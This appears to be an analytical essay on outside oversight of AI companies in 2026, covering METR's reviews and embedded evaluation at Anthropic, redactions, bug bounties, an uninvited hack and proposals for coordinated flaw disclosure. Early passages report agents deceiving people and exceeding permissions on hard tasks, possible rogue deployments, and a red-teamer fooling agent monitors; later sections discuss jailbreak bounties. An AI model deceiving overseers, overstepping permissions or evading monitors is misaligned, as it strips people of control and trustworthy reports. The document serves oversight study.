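METR mainly examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

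The evidence in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and incidents that the companies had reported to METR privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

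A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI that was trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

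That inference depends on models' plans appearing in their written reasoning. METR had a good technical reason to expect this, because the companies' most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It also had statements from the companies that they had not *intentionally* trained the reasoning to look legible. Those statements deserve less weight after what happened at Anthropic, because a company could make one truthfully and still have trained the reasoning that way by accident.

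METR had better terms for editorial control than in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. Each company received a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made small edits in response. But until a company had approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave the project without any announcement, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

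METR noted a company's redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions in these reviews, as it later did in the OpenAI investigation. It rarely pushed back on redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant to the conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

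METR's summary does not identify which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring. Customers and regulators would like to know this, and being named would give the company a strong reason to improve. The summary also does not list disagreements with individual companies or changes they made as a result. The report is more independent than the reviews of Anthropic's documents, but its findings are harder to trace to particular fixes.

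### Does drafting together help or compromise the reviewer?

Repeated exchanges were useful because they caught errors. METR would not have learned about the training pressure or the missing survey answer by reading Anthropic's report once and publishing an opinion. Anthropic did not seem to be hiding either one, but its staff checked what they thought they knew only because METR kept asking.

A reviewer who suggests improvements to an argument may end up partly judging its own work. Each round also removes objections the company can fix by rewriting a sentence, so the final review looks more favourable even if nothing has changed inside the company. Months of friendly cooperation may also make a reviewer more generous without its noticing, as the experiments on accountants and forensic experts suggest.

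So far there is little sign that this has happened to METR. Its review in May was tougher than the one in October, after nine months of working with the same company. But three reviews are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic may have written a weaker argument. Bowman and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 report, did not accept every criticism. They thought more discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. That was probably the right decision, because readers learn more from a published disagreement than from a text edited until both sides agree.

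Publishing two versions of each review is a good way to keep the benefits of cooperation while still showing readers which objections it removed. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first version, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. METR wrote that version after two weeks of private discussion, so it is not quite a first impression, but it marks the objections that Anthropic's private answers had resolved.

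As a further safeguard, METR could record its verdict before sending the company any suggestions, and have a second reviewer who took no part in the drafting judge the revised report. This would cost more and require the company to share its secrets with another outsider. A company could also still decline to commission a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

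## Evaluators working inside Anthropic, September to November 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, METR learned about Anthropic mostly by asking its staff questions, and they sometimes unknowingly gave wrong answers. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, can look up some of the answers. In a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators. He also asked the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

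Bank regulators have used a similar arrangement for decades, stationing examiners inside the largest banks to read internal records and question staff all year round. The examiners work for the state, so a bank can't send them away or edit their conclusions, and the regulator can order changes. The public learns little, though, because most of what examiners find stays confidential. Anthropic's evaluators, by contrast, can publish their main conclusions, but they are there at the company's invitation and can't order changes.

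### Accenture

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced was Accenture, a global consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) appeared on September 18, six days after the essay. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and will test models, attack them to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and check their safeguards.

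Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to employees. The evaluators could then report incidents and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. METR lacked this kind of access in 2025. An evaluator who had it might have noticed when Anthropic accidentally exposed a model's reasoning to training pressure.

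Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, hence the total in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). The money is for building capacity in the field, so we can't tell from the figure how much Accenture will earn from checking Anthropic or how many people will do that work.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The Gujarat trial's results support that preference. In its announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

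Even with pooled funding, Accenture would still have another interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice dedicated to Claude, and Anthropic (2025) expected about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on the model. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they would be criticising a product their colleagues had built a business on. In the inequality from the Gujarat section, *L*, the income an auditor stands to lose by reporting a failure, therefore includes income from that business as well as the evaluation fee.

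American securities rules generally bar an accounting firm from going into business with a company whose accounts it audits. No such rule applies to AI evaluators, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a standard that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could probably survive losing all its Claude business, so it may meet that standard as a firm. The standard would be more convincing if it also covered individuals, for example by barring anyone who sells Claude from deciding the evaluators' pay and promotion.

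### Six people from METR

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them company equipment and a place to work. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

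Having evaluators use company equipment is partly a security measure. In August, METR disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's publicly reachable systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but an AI company would have good reason to keep its training secrets off an outsider's laptop. But companies can usually monitor their own machines, so an evaluator who starts reading about a particular incident may alert the company to the inquiry before asking anyone a question.

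Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tested gpt-oss for OpenAI, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. Anthropic had meanwhile signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors.

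METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of around $71 million, which makes it less dependent on any one company's goodwill than a firm funded by fees. But METR uses the free model access it gets from companies for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a dispute with a company could disrupt that work as well as an audit.

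### From a veto to redactions

Anthropic held a veto over METR's spring reviews. The new arrangement gives it a right to redact instead, as METR had wanted. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, and EconoTimes reports that it can still require certain sensitive findings to be removed.

METR used its improved terms for two documents it published on November 5. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company is making progress and how much of the increase comes from AI. The other document reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had published a review of another part, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, on October 20. For both November documents, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had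 done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

These terms are clearly better for readers, who can now at least find out that something important is missing and roughly what kind of thing it is.

The right to redact "any non-public information" covers almost everything that an evaluator goes inside a company to see. The company can remove little from the report of a tester who used only the public product. As evaluators gain access to internal records, the company can redact more of their evidence, and the public may get a better-informed verdict but see less of the evidence behind it, as happened with the November assessment.

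### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic announced the embedded arrangement two weeks before it ended, so METR probably did most of the work under earlier, more limited access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

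METR described the access as unprecedented. It included measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given them, so its assessment was an examination of records.

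The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if the best score rose by 10 points a year before then and 19 points a year afterwards, the speed-up would be 1.9.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall pace in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
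| Growth of the index since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The overall estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state clearly what counts as success. Most of the METR team agreed with the estimate, which was based partly on evidence that readers cannot see.

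The 95% interval in the second row understates the uncertainty because it covers each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how difficult tasks are distributed, and METR thought that most of the alternatives fitted the data about as well as its own. Someone who accepted only the index could reasonably believe that progress had barely accelerated or had nearly tripled.

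METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the contrast with the following year.

Access to internal records affected the result. On public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this view became harder to maintain once METR added models that Anthropic had used internally but not released. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next.) Adding these models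 raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Because they had no release dates, METR used the date on which most employees got access. An outsider who followed only product launches would not have known the scores or the dates.

### How much of it came from AI

A company can improve its models faster by hiring more researchers or buying more chips. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR presented this as a subjective guess with substantial uncertainty.

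In interviews, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed to the speed-up. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that AI had led them to try many more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason.

In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right. Even if the figure were accurate, the company's research might not speed up as much. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day and a half may still wait a week for the computers to run it, and the company may learn less from ten quick experiments than from one good one.

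METR's twofold figure is also easy to confuse with a different one that matters for Anthropic's safety rules. METR compared the company's pace in 2026 with its earlier pace, while Anthropic's August report dealt with how the pace of its research compared with what it would be without AI.

As a rough calculation, if Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra AI help, so that help made it about 1.7 times as fast. But researchers were already using some AI during the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher number. The true figure could easily be above or below two, even if METR's central estimates are exactly right.

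### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described research at the company as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic also said in the report that it had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement (Benzinga, 2026).

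METR also read the fuller private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

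The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it was a poor summary of the private one. Few readers would have guessed from it that Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor was already above two. An auditor with only the public report could have questioned the evidence but would have had no way to discover the discrepancy.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. For the same reason, a company should probably act when it is plausible that its models have crossed such a threshold, without waiting until it is likely.

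Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety rules. This was Cotra's own reading of METR's report and the rules, and it is stronger than the wording in METR's review. Cotra had helped METR investigate OpenAI's agents but described METR's assessment of Anthropic as the work of colleagues.

The August report seems to address some of METR's earlier criticism. In May, METR (2026) had objected to Anthropic's focus on complete automation and recommended evidence that would reveal progress earlier than a staff survey would. By August, Anthropic was discussing the size of the speed-up and, at least in private, using leading indicators to estimate it. Anthropic may have been planning these changes anyway.

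METR's review came out late, sixteen weeks after July 15. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have done in that time what used to take about seven months. Brinsa similarly complains about the gap between an advance inside the company and its disclosure, because oversight has to happen in that period if models help to build their successors. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by starting work before the company finishes its own report, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators could also publish sooner.

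### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR marked these redactions. In its two other large investigations of 2026, the four-company report and the inquiry at OpenAI, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what METR marked.

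METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz particularly regrets the loss of METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration from continuing. METR reported finding none that clearly would, and readers have to take much of that on trust. The question of bottlenecks may matter more for forecasting than whether the current speed-up is 1.7 or 2.

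Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended them on X. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

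The argument has some force, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic would help competitors speed up their own. Anthropic's chief executive wants the industry to slow down, so the company has a safety reason not to publish such an account. It also has an equally good commercial reason, and an outsider cannot tell which one led to a particular redaction. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that the result left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

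Even full publication would not have produced a certain answer. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what it showed overall. This ambiguity is a reason to let more people see the evidence, because the result depends more on who interprets it. A second group might have reached a different conclusion from the same records.

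### Can readers rely on METR?

The review therefore depends more on METR's judgement than its earlier reviews did, and there are reasons to worry about that judgement that are unrelated to fees. AI safety is a small field in which evaluators and company researchers often know one another socially and may later work together. Months in the same office will strengthen those ties, and evaluators may not notice the effect on their judgement, just as the accountants and forensic experts didn't. Bank regulators rotate their examiners partly for this reason, but rotation requires enough qualified replacements.

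The team's size also limits what it can check. Fifteen interviews cover only a small part of a company with thousands of employees, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the central question. Six people with internal access can search more widely, but they still have to choose where to look, often with advice from the people they are checking.

The most serious weakness is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. It invited METR, as Chan and Huamani reported, and could turn down METR's requests during the assessment. A bank that refused its examiners' requests would be in trouble with the regulator. METR could embarrass Anthropic by publicising a refusal, but it still wouldn't get the records it had asked for.

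METR responds to such concerns by publishing the principles on which it works with companies and disclosing the terms of each assessment. It takes no money from the companies, and in this case it kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. These rules address pressures that a contract can regulate, but they can do little about friendship or the wish to be invited to the next assessment. METR has acknowledged that the wish to be invited back influenced its choices in earlier reports.

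The November findings are only limited evidence of METR's independence. Reporting that Anthropic was accelerating while its chief executive called for a slowdown may have taken less courage than it seems. Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and McCandlish agreed with much of the report. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. The criticism of "not yet by a factor of 2" is better evidence, because METR told readers that the company's public account had left out something important.

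Some of METR's staff also seem to have changed their minds. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. Mowshowitz had expected one and was surprised that the team had not.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. The November assessment is weakest on repeatability, because readers can question METR's treatment of the index but cannot redo the analysis that most influenced its conclusions.

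A second embedded team could check METR's estimate of the speed-up by working from the same internal data without seeing METR's answer. Neither SecureBio nor Accenture is an ideal choice, because SecureBio specialises in biology and Accenture has business ties to Anthropic, but another qualified group could do it. Publishing only the two estimates and the main reasons for any difference would reveal little more to Anthropic's competitors than the present report does. The check would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, except that two honest teams might disagree because the evidence is ambiguous. A large difference would therefore show how much the conclusion depends on the evaluator, but it would not prove that either team was biased.

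Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions if they were necessary to get it. But he wants the US Congress to see the full report, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could read the evidence without publishing it, which would largely answer the objection about helping competitors. They would need technical staff to understand the evidence. Unlike METR, they could compel Anthropic to hand over documents it would prefer to withhold.

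## Researchers who look without an invitation

METR's staff could look inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 because the company had invited them. Cathedral, a security startup only a few months old, also got into some of Anthropic's internal systems, but Anthropic had not selected it. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. When Cathedral's findings became public on October 26, Anthropic accused it of breaking the programme's rules.

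### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral is a startup founded by four former staff of DOGE, Elon Musk's short-lived agency for cutting US government spending. According to a draft report described in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way to reach Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. They got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

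Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to a spokesperson, Anthropic's monitoring had flagged "some of" the activity before Cathedral reported it. The spokesperson also said the company cut off access the same day and had no evidence of other intruders.

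The two companies also disagree about the timing. Logan Graham, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, said the hack took "several days" (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security*). Both figures could be right. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days failing to break into its software directly, and Cathedral may have counted only the time after it turned to the suppliers' products.

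Anthropic made two complaints about the rules. Graham called the approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on several flaws in third-party software. Such a limit makes sense because Anthropic can permit attacks on its own computers but not on a supplier's. But a real attacker would ignore the limit, so the finding is useful even if Cathedral should not have looked for it.

The other complaint, that Cathedral did not disclose the full extent of its activity, is more serious. A company that doesn't know everything a tester touched cannot tell which data to treat as exposed, or distinguish the tester's traces from a criminal's. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral said it had kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. That defence addresses how much data Cathedral accessed,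 but not whether it disclosed everything it did.

Cathedral didn't depend on Anthropic for fees, so it had little reason to spare the company, but it had reasons to make the finding sound dramatic. Investors had valued it at $1.4 billion, it sells security work to the US government, and one founder had reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had an equally good reason to play the finding down.

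A week later, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would help its staff attack its defences, using OpenAI's models. In September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI had also broken into OpenAI's systems uninvited, with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Breaking into one AI company can evidently help a security firm get work from another, which gives such firms a reason to look hard and to publicise what they find.

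### How a bug bounty works

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it through a platform such as HackerOne, which Anthropic uses, or Bugcrowd, which OpenAI uses. The platform's staff reject mistaken and duplicate reports and try to reproduce the flaw. The company then decides how severe the flaw is and how much to pay. Normally only the first person to report a flaw is paid.

Almost anyone can take part in the ordinary security programmes, but companies are more selective about who tests a model's refusal to help with weapons. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak for its ChatGPT agent, a single prompt that would get the model to answer a set of ten biology and chemistry questions it was supposed to refuse. Researchers had to apply, and those accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

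The scope of a programme determines which flaws earn money. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI decides case by case whether to pay for flaws outside its listed categories that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Google's programme for AI products excludes all jailbreaks and objectionable content and sends them to an ordinary feedback channel because, Google says, fixing them takes long-term work on the model rather than a single patch.

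| Programme | What earns money | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security, from April 2023 | Security flaws | $20,000 (smallest $200) |
| OpenAI security, from March 2025 | Security flaws | $100,000 |
| OpenAI security, from November 2026 | Security flaws | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI biology, 2025 | A universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
| Anthropic safeguards, May 2025 | A universal jailbreak on weapons questions | $25,000 |
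| Google AI products, from October 2025 | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

OpenAI's original range of bug bounty rewards comes from ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards*, and the company announced the first increase in *Security on the path to AGI*. The November 2026 maximum comes from Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

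OpenAI described the latest change as "more than quadrupling our rewards for critical findings". This is probably a new increase, although Wright could not tell whether it was the 2025 one again. *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) lists a maximum of $30,000 for a critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT, and $100,000 for exceptional finds. If $30,000 is more than four times the old maximum, a critical flaw used to earn less than $7,500. The maximum for exceptional finds, before bonuses, seems unchanged since March 2025.

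Researchers who find flaws generally cannot choose when to publish them. When OpenAI started its programme, its disclosure policy required them to keep the details confidential until its security team authorised release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. For some flaws, OpenAI reserves a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the entry stays private until disclosure. OpenAI credits finders by name or alias if they ask.

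Google's security team Project Zero has long followed a stricter rule than OpenAI's when it finds flaws in other companies' software. It ordinarily gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes it, whether or not a fix exists. OpenAI's policy also used a 90-day period, but left the final decision on publication to the company that had the flaw.

### What the bounties found

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its constitutional classifiers, filters that screen requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

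In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and let anyone try to get through eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic estimated that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid the winners $55,000 in total.

The second test was a more useful audit than the first because it covered a system closer to one that customers could use and the company published a bad result. Anthropic could also estimate the effort behind each success. Readers learn much less from a security bounty that reports only its total payout, since a low total may mean that the product is sound, the rewards are too small or hardly anyone looked.

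When Google set up a separate programme for AI products in October 2025, it said it had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws over the previous two years. It paid nearly $12 million for flaws of all kinds in 2024 alone. The small share for AI could reflect the narrow range of AI flaws that qualified for payment as easily as the quality of the products.

### What an uninvited researcher risks

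Companies usually promise not to sue researchers who stay within a bounty's rules. OpenAI, for instance, says it values "the input of hackers acting in good faith". Researchers who test a model in a way no programme covers have much less protection.

The most immediate risk is an account ban, which a company can impose without going to court and which can end a project overnight. Terms of service typically forbid users to get around safeguards or produce harmful content, and a safety researcher may have to do both. The company's automated systems may not distinguish the researcher from someone who really wants the harmful content. The image generator company Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its product would produce near-copies of film stills, and banned him again after he opened another account.

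Computer-misuse law is a bigger worry for people who enter a company's internal systems than for those who type questions into a chatbot. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed it, ruling that people entitled to use a computer do not break the law merely by using its information for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, states can still prosecute under their own laws, and a later administration can withdraw the policy. It also protects only research into security flaws, which may not include testing a model for bias or dangerous advice.

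In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that these risks discourage valuable research. They asked AI companies for a legal promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts for their work. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter in support.

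Anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be doing research. To address this, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or give suspended users a fair appeal with reasons. Vetting is easier to run, but it favours people with an institution behind them, and Southen would probably not have qualified. An appeal is open to everyone, but it comes after the ban and the company may still be judging its own case. Using both would work better than using either alone.

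Companies already run programmes that give chosen researchers free or early access. The 2024 proposal treats these as a poor substitute for a safe harbour, because a company can choose friendly researchers. A safe harbour also covers people the company would not have chosen.

### What companies and lawmakers have done since

After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security research to academic research on model safety, although Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. By adopting it, a company agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to exempt it from conflicting terms of service.

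HackerOne's text applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Cathedral went through other companies' software, so neither that text nor any promise by Anthropic alone would have clearly protected it.

American lawmakers and officials have done less. Researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks, to test generative AI for bias and other harms. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' terms and account bans, not from that law. This reasoning supports the case for asking companies to change their terms.

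European lawmakers have gone further. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. In December 2025 Portugal changed its cybercrime law to protect security researchers who meet conditions that include doing no damage, seeking no profit beyond their normal pay and promptly reporting what they find. Such a law has an advantage over a company's promise because it also applies to suppliers that have promised nothing. A firm in Cathedral's position would still have to show that it had reported everything.

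### One report for a flaw in many systems

Legal protection doesn't help much if the finder has nowhere to send the report. Nobody has publicly named the suppliers whose software let Cathedral in, as Chowdhary notes, so other customers of the same software may not know they are exposed.

Software built on shared standards has the same problem. Alt Security, a cybersecurity firm, found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. The affected developers included Amazon's cloud business. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that fixes exist for the five flaws that Alt Security has publicly identified, while many of those it disclosed privately remain unfixed. Careful researchers often wait for a fix before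 they publish, so the fixes may have led to the publicity rather than resulted from it.

Models can have the same flaws even when they share no software. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that prompts developed against small open models also got past the refusals of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. Someone who found such a flaw today would have to contact each company separately, in a different format and under different rules. One company might fix the flaw and let the finder publish while the others were still exposed.

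*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common system to deal with this. The paper defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A biased hiring tool or a leak of personal data would count.

Their system starts with a standard report form. The finder identifies the system and its version, describes the flaw and when it appeared, names the policy it violates, and estimates how severe and widespread it is and whom it affects. The finder also supplies whatever others need to reproduce it. For a flaw that shows up only sometimes, such as a model giving worse medical advice to one group of patients, the finder supplies statistics rather than a single striking example. If the flaw has already hurt someone, the finder also gives details of the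 harm.

The finder would then send the report to a coordination centre, which would pass it to everyone who needs it. For a flaw in an open model, that might include the developer, the websites that distribute the model and the businesses that have built products on it. The centre would also help set a publication date so that one company's announcement did not expose the rest. Software security has had a similar centre since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center opened at Carnegie Mellon University after a self-spreading program disabled much of the early internet.

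In a hypothetical case, a graduate student finds a prompt that gets past the filters of five companies. The centre sends all five the report on the same day and sets a 60-day deadline. Three companies fix the flaw within a month, one disputes its severity and one does not reply. On day 60, the student can publish a general description and the centre can record which companies responded, but the centre may have to withhold the prompt because it still works on two products.

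AI flaws strain this arrangement more than ordinary software flaws do. A developer can often fix an ordinary bug with a few lines of code. But a jailbreak may reflect something the model learned throughout its training, so a filter that blocks one version may miss the next. People can also keep using a flawed open model for years after the developer has released a better one. A fixed disclosure deadline could therefore give attackers useful details while users still have no remedy. The centre would need the power to delay publication of the dangerous details, but not of the flaw's existence.

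The centre would also attract very many reports, many of them trivial or written by AI. A standard form helps staff sort them, but someone has to pay for that work. If the AI companies pay, they should not also choose the staff who decide which reports matter.

### The company as buyer

Bounties reward researchers for finding failures, whereas auditors paid by the company they audit are usually under pressure to find few. But the company being tested still decides which failures qualify for a bounty and how much to pay.

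Bounty programmes pay for flaws a company can patch, so researchers who want to earn money will look for those. OpenAI requires a flaw outside its listed categories to have discrete remediation steps. That is reasonable for a repair budget, but it excludes a model's general tendency to mislead its users. A bounty would not have led an outsider to discover that Anthropic had put pressure on its models' written reasoning during training, because METR needed staff to answer questions about non-public records to find this out. Bounty hunters mostly have black-box access, and their best findings concern what an attacker can do from outside.

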